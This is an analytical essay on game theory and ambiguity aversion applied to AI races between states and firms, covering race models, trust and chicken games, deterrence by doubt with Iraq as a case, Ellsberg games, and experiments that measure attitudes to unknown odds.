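None of these economists was writing about treaties, so what follows is inferred from their models. The simplest term to add to the agreement is a penalty for leaving. In the first example, after the news, racing scores only 3.3 more than settling, so a penalty slightly above 3.3 would keep the government in. More ambiguity requires a larger penalty, which would have to exceed 16.7 if the chance of black could be anything from 0 to two thirds.

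A government that understood its own caution would want this penalty for leaving to apply to itself, because it would otherwise expect to leave, and the agreement would be worth no more to it than a race. It would not expect to incur the penalty, because the penalty would keep it in the agreement. The penalty should probably lapse if there is strong evidence that the rival has cheated. Otherwise, an honest party could be trapped in the agreement.

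Staged reviews could help if each stage is self-contained. Epstein and Schneider attribute the difficulty to choices whose results are still unsettled after the next round of news. An agreement could deliver some benefits before each review, such as shared computing power or access to models. A government deciding whether to continue would then be deciding mostly about the next stage. This approach is limited because dominance cannot be delivered in stages.

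The parties could also schedule reviews so that unsettling news arrives together with evidence about compliance. In the first example, once a review rules out a stall, the chance that settling is right could be as low as a third. The government would stay if the same review also showed that this chance was above 0.4. The parties can feasibly time inspectors' findings this way, but it is much harder to time news of AI progress, which the companies announce themselves.

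Finally, the parties could fix their responses to inspections in advance. Siniscalchi mentions binding contracts and delegation to an agent or a machine as ways for a person to commit. States have no court to enforce such a contract, but they could agree that a suspicious verdict automatically leads to a second inspection, then to a suspension of benefits, and only then to a right to leave. The government should bind itself to follow the inspectors' verdicts if they are known to be right 90 per cent of the time, but would do better to bind itself to ignore them if they may be right only 20 per cent of the time.

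A stronger form of commitment removes the option to race, for instance by placing advanced chips under joint control. Siniscalchi argues that a person who foresees a reversal would support removing the tempting option at the start, while expecting to resent its absence later. A government would face a greater risk than resentment, because it would be helpless if its rival could still race. It should therefore agree only if the rival gives up the option at the same time and each side can check that the other has done so.

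## Games between ambiguity-averse rivals

In most of the examples so far, one party has made the decision and its rival's behaviour has been part of the uncertainty. But the rival is deciding too, and may be just as cautious and suspicious. Game theory's standard solution for such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each player does as well as it can given what the others do. It excludes ambiguity about the rival, because it assumes that each player forecasts the others' behaviour correctly and trusts the forecast completely.

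### AI races with known probabilities

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early and very simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams. Lowering safety therefore helps a team win, and teams lower it more when enmity is high, or when μ is small and capability matters little.

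Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, both teams then take full precautions and there is no chance of disaster. The chance is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that sees its rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Teams that don't know any capabilities can't tell when taking a risk would help them win. Full openness can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little.

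This ignorance is risk rather than ambiguity, because every team knows the range of capabilities and that all values in it are equally likely. Maxmin reasoning would not produce the same caution. In this example, a team that thought it might be hopelessly behind would have a worst-case payoff of 0 at every level of safety, so it could not use the rule to decide how careful to be.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adapts the model to two states that either pause or race. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if the winner raced, and never if it paused. The model produces four situations. In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

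Suppose the states are evenly matched, losing is worth nothing, and σ, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty, is 0.1. The formulas in the appendix imply that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust situation, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If σ is 0.2, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Subversion requires one state to be ahead. For example, if σ is 0.1, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, and the harm from a catastrophe is twice the value of a safe win, then the leader pauses and the laggard races.

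The paper concludes that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages restraint. But one of the two states always wins in the model, so σ seems to measure how much luck affects who wins. The more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners, which is a sensible reason for restraint. The states know exactly how much luck is involved, though, so the model does not show what they would do if the odds were unknown.

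Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed.

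Under the standard theory of investment, great uncertainty is a reason to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead by modeling the race as a contest in which each side wants to move first.

### Trusting a forecast only partly

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proposed an equilibrium for players who doubt their own forecasts in 1994, and Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey have developed the idea since. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, give a version that is easy to apply. A player forecasts what its rival will do, but also puts a weight g on the rival making whatever move would hurt the player most. For a purely pessimistic player, the value of an action a is

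V(a) = (1 − g) E[u(a)] + g m(a)

where E[u(a)] is the expected utility of a under the forecast and m(a) is the lowest utility that a could bring. In equilibrium, the forecast includes only moves that are best for the rival, given the rival's own doubts. If g is 0 for everybody, this is a Nash equilibrium.

The formula is the contamination model again, but here the estimate in doubt is a forecast of someone's behaviour. It is also a case of maxmin expected utility, where the set of priors contains every distribution that gives the forecast a weight of at least 1 − g.

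Eichberger and colleagues illustrate the effect of doubt with a firm that is considering entering a monopolist's market. The firm would earn 10 if the monopolist shared the market and lose 30 in a price war. A price war would hurt the monopolist too, so the firm correctly expects it to share. But if the firm doubts its forecast and puts weight g on a price war, entering is worth 10(1 − g) − 30g, which is positive only if g is below 0.25. A more doubtful firm stays out, even though its forecast is right. This can't happen in a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that fully trusted the same forecast would enter.

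### A trust game and a game of chicken

Suppose two states each decide whether to pause or race. Like the running example, the values below are illustrative.

| | Trust game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 70 | 70 |
| Pausing alone | 20 | 20 |
| Racing alone | 60 | 100 |
| Both race | 40 | 0 |

In the trust game, a state that races may lose control of its AI, so racing alone is worth less than a joint pause. A state that expects its rival to pause values pausing at 70(1 − g) + 20g = 70 − 50g and racing at 60(1 − g) + 40g = 60 − 20g. It pauses only if g is below one third. If g is higher, it races even though it expects its rival to pause.

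The rival can work this out, so it will expect a race and join it. One doubtful state is enough to end cooperation, however much the other state trusts it. A mutual race is an equilibrium at every level of doubt, because a state that expects its rival to race already expects the worst case, and more doubt doesn't change its choice.

As with the doubtful settlement earlier, protecting a side against betrayal helps more than improving the bargain. Adding 15 to the value of pausing alone raises the limit on g from 0.33 to 0.67, while adding the same amount to the value of a joint pause raises it only to 0.56.

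Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In this game, a mutual race is a catastrophe, but racing alone brings dominance. A state that expects restraint again values pausing at 70 − 50g, but it values racing at 100 − 100g, so it races if g is below 0.6 and pauses if g is above 0.6. A state that expects its rival to race pauses whatever its g, because pausing yields 20 and racing yields 0. When both states have a g above 0.6, the only equilibrium is a joint pause.

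Two very doubtful states therefore get 70 each without signing anything. Whether both gain from their doubt depends on what they would have done without it. Without doubt, there are two equilibria in which one state races and the other gives way. The racing state gets 100, so a joint pause would leave it 30 worse off and the other state 50 better off. In a third equilibrium, each state races with a probability of 0.6. Both then race 36 per cent of the time, and each state's expected payoff is only 40, so doubt makes both better off than they would be in this equilibrium.

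The joint pause requires both states to be doubtful. If one state has a g of 0.8 and the other a g of 0.1, the doubtful one pauses while the other races, and the doubtful one ends up subordinate. Governments therefore have a reason to seem bold. Eichberger and colleagues find a similar motive among firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. An owner can gain by hiring a manager who is more optimistic than the owner, because rivals who expect the manager to produce a lot will produce less themselves. Voters might choose a bold leader for the same reason, but if voters in both countries did so, they would risk a mutual race.

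### When doubt encourages restraint

Doubt has opposite effects in the two games because one state's restraint affects the other's incentives differently. In the trust game, a state gains 10 by pausing instead of racing if its rival pauses, and loses 20 if its rival races. Restraint by one state therefore encourages it in the other, and economists call such choices strategic complements. In chicken, a state loses 30 by pausing if its rival pauses, and gains 20 if its rival races. Restraint by one state now discourages it in the other, so the choices are strategic substitutes. A doubtful state gives extra weight to the possibility that its rival will race, which makes it less restrained in the trust game and more restrained in chicken.

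In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey (2002) studied this contrast in symmetric games and applied it to donations. People who are unsure what others will give may give more, so ambiguity can reduce free-riding. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper report some experimental support for the contrast.

Doubt about each other can lead two competing producers to limit output without an agreement. Suppose the price of a product is 1 minus the firms' combined output, and each unit costs 0.25 to make. Firms without doubts produce 0.25 each. If g is 0.2, each firm worries that the other will produce enough to drive the price to zero, and so produces only about 0.23. Their profits rise by 7 per cent, more than half of the 12.5 per cent they could gain by forming a cartel. If race effort worked like output, mutual suspicion would slow the race a little.

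The result for substitutes is less general. Eichberger and colleagues point out that when the players differ, the effect depends on whose best response shifts more, as it did when a cautious state faced a bold one.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, Eichberger and Kelsey (2013) separate the amount of ambiguity from players' attitude to it in games with strategic complements. If such a game has several equilibria, enough ambiguity leaves only one. This equilibrium is at or below the lowest of the original equilibria if players are sufficiently pessimistic, and at or above the highest if they are sufficiently optimistic.

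Doubt makes no difference if one choice is better whatever the rival does. If racing alone were worth 100 and a mutual race 40, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would race at every value of g. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common assumption that the AI race has this form. It lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, and these do affect which game the states are playing.

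The AI models described above mostly involve complements. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut more corners when their rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. If these models are right, doubt about a rival's restraint will usually make an AI race worse.

Armstrong and colleagues' model and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* both assume that the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, so a second reckless racer adds no danger. In reality, two racing states might go to war, or either might lose control of a system before anyone had won. A mutual race would then be much worse than a one-sided one, and the game would be closer to chicken. How dangerous suspicion is therefore depends partly on how much danger the second racer adds.

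### A model of peace-making

Eichberger and colleagues also apply their theory to peace processes. Two parties each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort a party makes lowers its payoff by c, partly because of threats from extremists in its own camp. If both make a full effort, they achieve peace, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise, each gets a benefit of only ε(s₁ + s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the two efforts and ε is less than a quarter.

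If c is below ε, both parties make a full effort, and if c is above 1 − ε, neither makes any. Doubt does not change either result. Between these limits there are two equilibria, one with peace and one with no effort. Enough pessimism leaves only the no-effort equilibrium, and enough optimism leaves only the peaceful one. Eichberger and colleagues think most serious conflicts fall in this range.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the cost c is 0.5. A party that expects full effort from the other side values making the effort at 0.5 − 0.9g and not making it at 0.1 − 0.1g, so it makes the effort only if g is below 0.5. If c falls to 0.3, the limit on g rises to 0.75. An optimist puts weight on the other side's best move instead of its worst. When c is 0.5, an optimist that expects no effort from the other side will still make one if its weight on the best move is above 0.5. When c is 0.3, the weight only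 needs to be above 0.25.

An agreement on AI would have much the same structure if nearly all the benefit depended on both sides complying fully. Reducing the domestic burden of compliance would then make an agreement more robust to distrust, even if the rival became no more trustworthy. The model is less useful if partial compliance also brings large benefits, because doubtful governments might start with small steps.

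Ambiguity can sometimes help rivals make peace. Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, argued in 2003 that the Northern Irish peace process would not have got so far without ambiguity about almost everything, including the commitment to give up weapons. In the model, this kind of ambiguity helps only if the parties respond to it with hope.

### What rivals learn about each other

So far g has been a given number. Koessler and Pahlke, in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, instead derive doubt from what players can observe. Their players learn only part of how others have behaved. In a maxmin self-confirming equilibrium, each player makes the choice with the best worst case across all behaviour by others that fits what it has learned. If players have perfect information about past behaviour, this is a Nash equilibrium.

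One of their examples involves ten potential volunteers, who could be laboratories deciding whether to try to develop a safety method useful to all of them. Each attempt fails half the time and costs a third, and success is worth 1 to every laboratory. With full information, only one laboratory tries in an equilibrium without randomising, because a second attempt would raise the chance of success only from a half to three quarters, which is worth less to the laboratory than the attempt costs. Four attempts would be best for the group, raising the total value after costs from about 4.7 with one attempt to about 8.0.

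Now suppose the laboratories learn only that at least one of them is trying. Each of the four that are trying fears that it is alone, so it continues. The other six fear that only one is trying, but even then a second attempt would cost the laboratory making it more than it is worth, so they do not try. Four attempts are therefore an equilibrium, but so is any other number from one to ten, so the announcement does not guarantee the best result.

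Koessler and Pahlke also describe an arrangement in which each volunteer can observe some of the others but not all. Four attempts are then an equilibrium if everyone puts a weight of at least 0.62 on the worst case and the remaining weight on the best case, so the laboratories do not have to consider only the worst case.

Coarse information raises contributions here because the laboratories' efforts are substitutes. Koessler and Pahlke show that it can reduce contributions when efforts are complements, since each player then needs to know that the others are doing enough. A body monitoring an AI agreement might therefore do better giving only vague information about shared safety research, but exact information about whether each state had paused.

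Such a body would probably struggle to make this work for long. Koessler and Pahlke assume that somebody holds a full record of past behaviour and controls what the players see, but there is no long record of comparable AI races, and states spy on each other. The method also works by leaving the players more worried than the facts justify, and they would trust the monitor less if they found out.

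Eichberger and Kelsey describe work by Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues in which players learn how others behave in situations that arise, but remain unsure how they would behave in situations that never do. States that have always raced know a good deal about how their rivals race, but nothing about how those rivals would respond to a pause. This uncertainty could keep a race going even if each state would respond to a rival's pause by pausing too.

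### Disputes over the right equilibrium

Theorists disagree about what a player may reasonably fear. The equilibrium used for the two games above allows a state to fear moves that its rival has no reason to make. In 1996, Lo proposed a stricter equilibrium, in which players are certain that their opponents will choose best replies. Under it, two states in the trust game that expect each other to pause cannot also fear a race, since neither would gain by starting one. The joint pause then survives, so the conclusion that doubt destroys cooperation depends on allowing states to fear irrational behaviour.

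Eichberger and Kelsey object that the stricter concept predicts nearly the same behaviour as Nash equilibrium, and so cannot explain departures from it. The same is true of several theories in which players randomise and the ambiguity concerns the probabilities they use. With only two players, an observer could not distinguish these theories from Nash equilibrium by the players' behaviour.

The looser concept seems to suit AI better. Eichberger and Kelsey interpret the remaining doubt as a worry that the opponent is irrational, or that the player has misunderstood the game. Both worries are reasonable when a government can't be sure how much its rival values dominance, or whether the rival's leaders control their own laboratories.

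Theorists also disagree about how to identify a player's forecast when the player has many priors. Dow and Werlang's definition can give more than one answer, and Massimo Marinacci's can give none. Eichberger and Kelsey count a move as part of the forecast only if every prior gives it a positive probability. In the trust game, a state that mostly expects a pause has one prior that puts no weight on a race, so its forecast excludes racing even though it fears a race.

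Hartmann and Kelsey (2024), in *Location Invariance and Games with Ambiguity*, try to hold the amount of ambiguity constant while letting the forecast vary. On their definition, a player who puts a chance between 20 and 60 per cent faces as much ambiguity as one who puts it between 10 and 50 per cent, because the two ranges are equally wide. A player can then face the same ambiguity about its rival whatever the rival does. Hartmann and Kelsey prove that an equilibrium always exists under this assumption, even for optimistic players, whereas Eichberger and Kelsey's proof covers only certain games with complements. The assumption of constant ambiguity fits an arms agreement less well, since inspectors may find it much easier to confirm that a state has paused than to estimate how fast it is racing.

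None of these theories determines how large g is. Eichberger and colleagues suspect that it falls as players see their opponents behave as forecast. This cannot happen in a game played only once, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions. In a series of trust games, a few short pauses with little at stake might bring g below one third and make a longer pause possible. In a series of games of chicken, the same experience could bring g below 0.6, and each state would then be confident enough of its rival's restraint to race.

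## Deliberate ambiguity about capabilities and intentions

A state or company can keep its rivals guessing by hiding a fact, such as whether it has a weapon, or by making the odds hard to know. Diplomats call both "strategic ambiguity", but in the terms used here hiding a fact often creates only risk, because rivals still have a fair idea of the odds. The difference matters when the rival is averse to ambiguity.

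### Deterrence by doubt

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a great power facing a small state that may be developing weapons of mass destruction. The small state decides in secret whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The great power then decides whether to attack. The great power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which attacks even an armed state; or an opportunist, which attacks if it knows the small state is unarmed but not if it knows the state is armed. The small state may be normal or "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists, and inspectors can't tell which.

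If inspections always reveal whether the small state is armed, it has a strong reason to arm, because an opportunist will attack it if it is unarmed. If it refuses inspections, an opportunist has to consider that it might be armed. This "deterrence by doubt" partly replaces real weapons, so the small state has less reason to buy them.

The following numbers fit the model's assumptions. Only the great power knows its gain from attacking an unarmed state, which is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. It loses an extra 10 if it attacks an armed state. It loses 2 by leaving a normal armed state alone and 12 by leaving a crazy one alone. One small state in ten is crazy. The small state loses 2.56 by starting a weapons programme, which works 80 per cent of the time. It loses 10 if it is attacked, or 2 if it has weapons to defend itself.

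| | Full inspections | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal small state starts a programme | 100% | 37.5% |
| Chance that the small state is armed | 80% | 35% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 15% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | 22% | 40% |

Doubt about whether a small state is armed gives it some protection when it is unarmed, and more than halves the chance that it has weapons. But attacks become nearly twice as common, because any great power with more than 2 to gain now gambles that the state is unarmed. About 9 per cent of the time the gamble is a mistake, and an opportunist attacks an armed state that it would have left alone if it had known about the weapons.

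Every type of great power is still better off without inspections in this example. Doves face fewer weapons, and attackers meet less resistance. The normal small state does slightly worse without inspections, with a payoff of −4 instead of −3.8 before subtracting the small cost of inspections. Baliga and Sjöström count an attacker's gains as benefits, so their finding that a great power may prefer ambiguity doesn't mean that ambiguity prevents war.

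The result also depends on the cost of the weapons programme. Above about 3.04, a normal state would not arm even under full inspection, and inspections would be good for the great power, as is usually thought. Below about 2.20, some opportunists would prefer inspections, and below about 1.41 the small state would arm whether or not inspectors came.

In the model, an armed state gives up the chance to deter opportunists by showing its weapons, because the great power might take the display as a sign that the state is crazy. Armed and unarmed states therefore both turn inspectors away, so a refusal doesn't show whether a state is armed.

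Baliga and Sjöström also let the great power send a message first. For programme costs between about 1.48 and 2.20, opportunists, who fall between hawks and doves, demand inspections because they would use the information. Hawks and doves have already decided what to do and only want the small state to stay unarmed, so both send a conciliatory message, which means that a friendly message may come from a hawk.

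### Iraq before 2003

Baliga and Sjöström's leading example is Saddam Hussein's Iraq. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in the summer of 1991. *The Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study based on captured documents and interviews, describes a later meeting at which Saddam told his Revolutionary Command Council that Iraq had no such weapons. When somebody suggested removing all doubt, he refused because he thought a declaration might encourage Israel to attack. The account comes from Ali Hassan al-Majid, one of his closest associates.

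*Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the Iraq Survey Group's report on its search for weapons of mass destruction, identifies Iran as Saddam's main worry. He considered an American invasion the greatest danger to his regime but thought it very unlikely. He wanted Iran and Israel to believe he might have the weapons, but he needed the United Nations to believe he had none so that it would lift its sanctions. The Survey Group concluded that the regime never resolved this contradiction.

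Late in 2002 Saddam moved towards cooperation, which made matters worse. Commanders told their units to search for leftover chemical agents and to delete the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. American intelligence intercepted one such conversation, and on 5 February 2003 the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented it as evidence of concealment. After a decade of Iraqi deception, analysts could not tell whether Iraq was clearing out old weapons or hiding them. Some senior Iraqis were themselves unsure whether the weapons existed, and at least one came to think they might because Western governments were so confident.

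Iraq is an imperfect fit for the model. In the main version, a state that admits it is unarmed invites an attack from opportunists. But Debs and Monteiro, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argue that the United States invaded mainly to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which it thought would cause a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. A government with that motive does not want to attack a state it knows is unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström mention this type in passing, as a "tough dove", but leave it out of their main analysis.

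Suppose a tough dove loses 1 if it attacks an unarmed target, 2 if it attacks an armed one, and 3 if it leaves an armed one alone. It does nothing if it knows that the target has no weapons, and attacks if it thinks the chance of weapons is above one half. Doubt about the target's weapons does not deter such a government and may be the only reason for the war. Inspections that both sides trusted would have prevented it.

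Researchers also disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) emphasises that Iraq's leaders had no good way to get rid of the sanctions, because both further admissions about the country's weapons programmes and continued denial made relief less likely. The leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates, who went on behaving as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. On this account, much of the doubt about Iraq's weapons came from fear and disorganisation. Saddam's remark about Israel is good evidence that he saw some use in that doubt, but it doesn't show that every obstruction of the inspectors was part of a plan.

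### Making the odds unknowable

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the great power never learns whether the small state is armed, but it can work out that the chance is 35 per cent. Sass (2013) studies players who can also hide the odds, in *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity*. Players in standard game theory can conceal what they will do by randomising, for instance by rolling a die. In an Ellsberg game, which Sass developed with Frank Riedel, a player can instead draw from an urn like Ellsberg's. Everyone might know that between 30 and 50 of its 100 balls are red, but nobody, including the player using the urn, knows the exact number. All the players are maxmin choosers.

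Sass's main illustration is a negotiation that Joseph Greenberg devised. Two small countries, A and B, choose between peace and war. A chooses first, and B gets a choice only if A chooses peace. If war breaks out, a superpower has to punish one of them but can't tell which started it.

| | A gets | B gets | Superpower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose peace | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A starts a war, superpower punishes A | 0 | 9 | 1 |
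| A starts a war, superpower punishes B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B starts a war, superpower punishes A | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| B starts a war, superpower punishes B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Let P be the chance that the superpower punishes A. A can expect 9(1 − P) from starting a war, and B can expect 9P. Peace is worth 4 to each, so A keeps the peace only if P is at least 5/9, and B only if P is at most 4/9. No value of P meets both conditions. At P = 1/2, for example, each country expects 4.5 from war. The superpower therefore cannot keep the peace with a coin or any other device whose odds the countries know. In the only Nash equilibrium, war is certain and the superpower gets 0.5 on average.

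Now suppose the countries know only that P lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each judges war by the odds that are worst for itself, which are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Both therefore value war at 3.6 and prefer peace. Any range that extends below 4/9 and above 5/9 has this effect. The superpower has no reason to change its policy, since it gets 4 and never has to punish anyone.

The countries keep the peace only if they are quite pessimistic. Under alpha-maxmin, with P between 0.4 and 0.6, they must put a weight above 0.78 on the worst case. If P could be anything from 0 to 1, a weight above 0.56 is enough, so the countries can be less pessimistic when the superpower is vaguer. Countries that took the midpoint of the range as their estimate would go to war however vague the superpower was. Sass also proves that ordinary Nash equilibria remain equilibria when players can use these urns, so war is still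 an equilibrium, and the superpower can't avoid it by becoming vague on its own.

Greenberg had in mind the talks between Egypt and Israel that the United States mediated after the 1973 war. Henry Kissinger, who led the mediation, later wrote that both sides feared punishment if the talks broke down, and that this fear helped the talks succeed. Sass calls the story first evidence that Ellsberg games describe real events. The evidence is thin because governments can fear punishment without assuming the worst odds, and nothing in the story shows that Kissinger deliberately made the odds unknowable.

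Sass acknowledges that other theories can also produce peace in this game without ambiguity. If A believed that P was 0.6 and B believed that it was 0.4, each would have a single probability and both would keep the peace. Since the superpower never punished anyone, neither would find out that its belief was wrong.

Ambiguity also fails against an opponent that can make itself indifferent to it. In one of Sass's games, a player wins 3 if both players show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 otherwise. If that player shows heads one third of the time, its expected payoff is 1/3 whatever the other does, so the other's urn has no effect. A state that could survive anything its rival might do would be equally hard to influence through ambiguity.

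Greenberg's game does not fit the race between the United States and China well, because no superpower stands above them. It may fit a government overseeing two AI companies that have promised each other to slow down. If the government could not tell which company had cheated first, uncertainty about whom it would punish might deter both from cheating. But the companies would have good reason to demand a clear rule instead, and a court might side with them.

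### When doubt provokes an attack

Vagueness deters war in Greenberg's game because a country risks the worst case only if it starts one. The same caution makes a government act when restraint leads to the worst case.

Suppose the tough dove thinks the chance that its rival is armed lies anywhere between 0 and 0.8. An expected utility maximiser using the midpoint, 0.4, would score an attack at −1.4 and waiting at −1.2, so it would wait. A maxmin chooser would use 0.8, the worst case for both options, and score an attack at −1.8 and waiting at −2.4. It would therefore attack, even though the rival may have no weapons.

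The effect of doubt also depends on what the doubt is about. Suppose the great power in the first example uses maxmin and again puts the chance of weapons between 0 and 0.8. If it is sure that only one armed state in ten is crazy, it attacks only if its gain is above 5.6, compared with 2 before, so doubt about weapons deters it. But if it thinks the chance that an armed state is crazy could be as high as 90 per cent, it attacks whenever its gain is above −0.8, so even some doves would attack. A state that hopes to benefit from being vague about its capabilities therefore needs to be clear about its intentions.

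Secrecy about a lead in AI could easily provoke the laggard. If it cannot see what the leader has built, it may be unable to rule out that the leader is only months from a decisive advantage. Waiting could then lead to the worst possible outcome. As in the earlier example of a laggard that could strike, trusting the leader's promises slightly less can be enough to make it attack. If it cannot strike, it may race harder.

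Bluffing by the weaker side can backfire too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount how Nikita Khrushchev declared in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

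### Secret and open capabilities in an AI race

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a general model of such races, with advanced AI as one of its applications. It adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, so that a better performance (capability minus safety) makes winning likelier but not certain. If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

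where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

The race is again at least as safe when neither state knows any capabilities as when each knows only its own. Whether openness about both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy depends on m. In the paper's main example, openness is more dangerous when m is above about 6, as Armstrong and colleagues had found, and safer when m is below that.

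When states can see each other's capabilities, closely matched states cut safety, as in the earlier model, but states that are far apart compete less. If the better performer is certain to win, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.09 ahead takes a tenth of full precautions and the laggard takes a hundredth. If the lead is 0.9 or more, the leader takes full precautions and the laggard takes a tenth. As luck matters more, states gain less from cutting corners, and closely matched states that can see each other's capabilities become careful sooner than states that have to guess.

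Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and less so when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. Publishing evidence that two developers are nearly level could be dangerous if the next AI systems are mostly larger versions of current ones, but it might calm the race if progress depends on new ideas. People inside the companies can probably judge best which case applies, and they also decide what to publish.

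The paper also considers a version in which the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. With enmity at 0.9, states that know neither their own capabilities nor their rival's choose 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's precautions matter, unless the maximum level of safety was already limiting their choice. A state's caution slows only that state, while its rival shares the benefit. This version seems closer to AI, where several developers may run dangerous systems before anyone has won.

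The paper's example of secrecy preventing a race is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not respond with programmes of their own. The example illustrates the model but does not test it, because South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to build such weapons anyway.

Like the earlier model, this one involves risk rather than ambiguity. Under ambiguity, a leader that uses maxmin may know that it is ahead but not by how much. If it takes the rival's precautions as given, its worst case is the closest possible rival, so it chooses its own precautions as if its lead were the smallest possible. A laggard that hides its weakness can therefore cause such a leader to take fewer safety precautions, even if neither wants a disaster.

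### What AI developers reveal

In 2026, governments and companies agreed to or proposed company audits, a US–China incident channel and outside evaluators, which deal mainly with precautions. An auditor can confirm that a company is careful without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. Theoretical models give some support for disclosing precautions but not capabilities, since this makes intentions clearer without revealing how close the race is. But it does little to reassure a government that fears what a rival has built and not yet released.

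Outsiders should be slow to treat such silence as strategy. A company may hold a model back because testing is unfinished, criminals could misuse it, it costs too much to run, or competitors would copy it. None of these reasons involves deterring rivals through doubt, but a rival would see the same silence in each case. Even in Saddam's case, where there is an account of what he told his inner circle about the uses of doubt, historians still argue over how much of Iraq's behaviour it explains.

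A developer could reassure a rival that uses maxmin, while keeping most of its secrets, by showing that none of its unreleased systems gives it a decisive lead. But it is hard to prove that something does not exist, as Iraq found in 2002, and it would be harder for an AI model, which can be copied, than for a stock of chemical shells.

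## Experiments with students and the general public

A leader's secrecy can calm or provoke a rival, depending on how the rival feels about unknown odds. Most of the models so far assume that the rival fears the worst. Experimenters have tested this assumption for decades, mostly by asking students to bet small sums on coloured chips.

### Measuring attitudes to ambiguity

The simplest method, Ellsberg's, is to ask people to choose between an urn with a known mix of balls and one with an unknown mix. This shows the direction of a preference but not its strength, and people with no preference still have to pick one.

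A matching probability measures the strength of ambiguity aversion. It is the known chance of winning that a person finds exactly as good as the unknown bet. If someone would swap a bet on red from the unknown urn for a known 43 per cent chance of winning, but no lower, they give up 7 percentage points to avoid the ambiguity.

Other researchers replace urns with natural events, such as share prices or the weather. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes a 2018 survey of about 300 investors and 230 non-investors in the Netherlands. They answered questions about a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign stock index, and Bitcoin. However, a low matching probability may only mean that the person thinks the event is unlikely.

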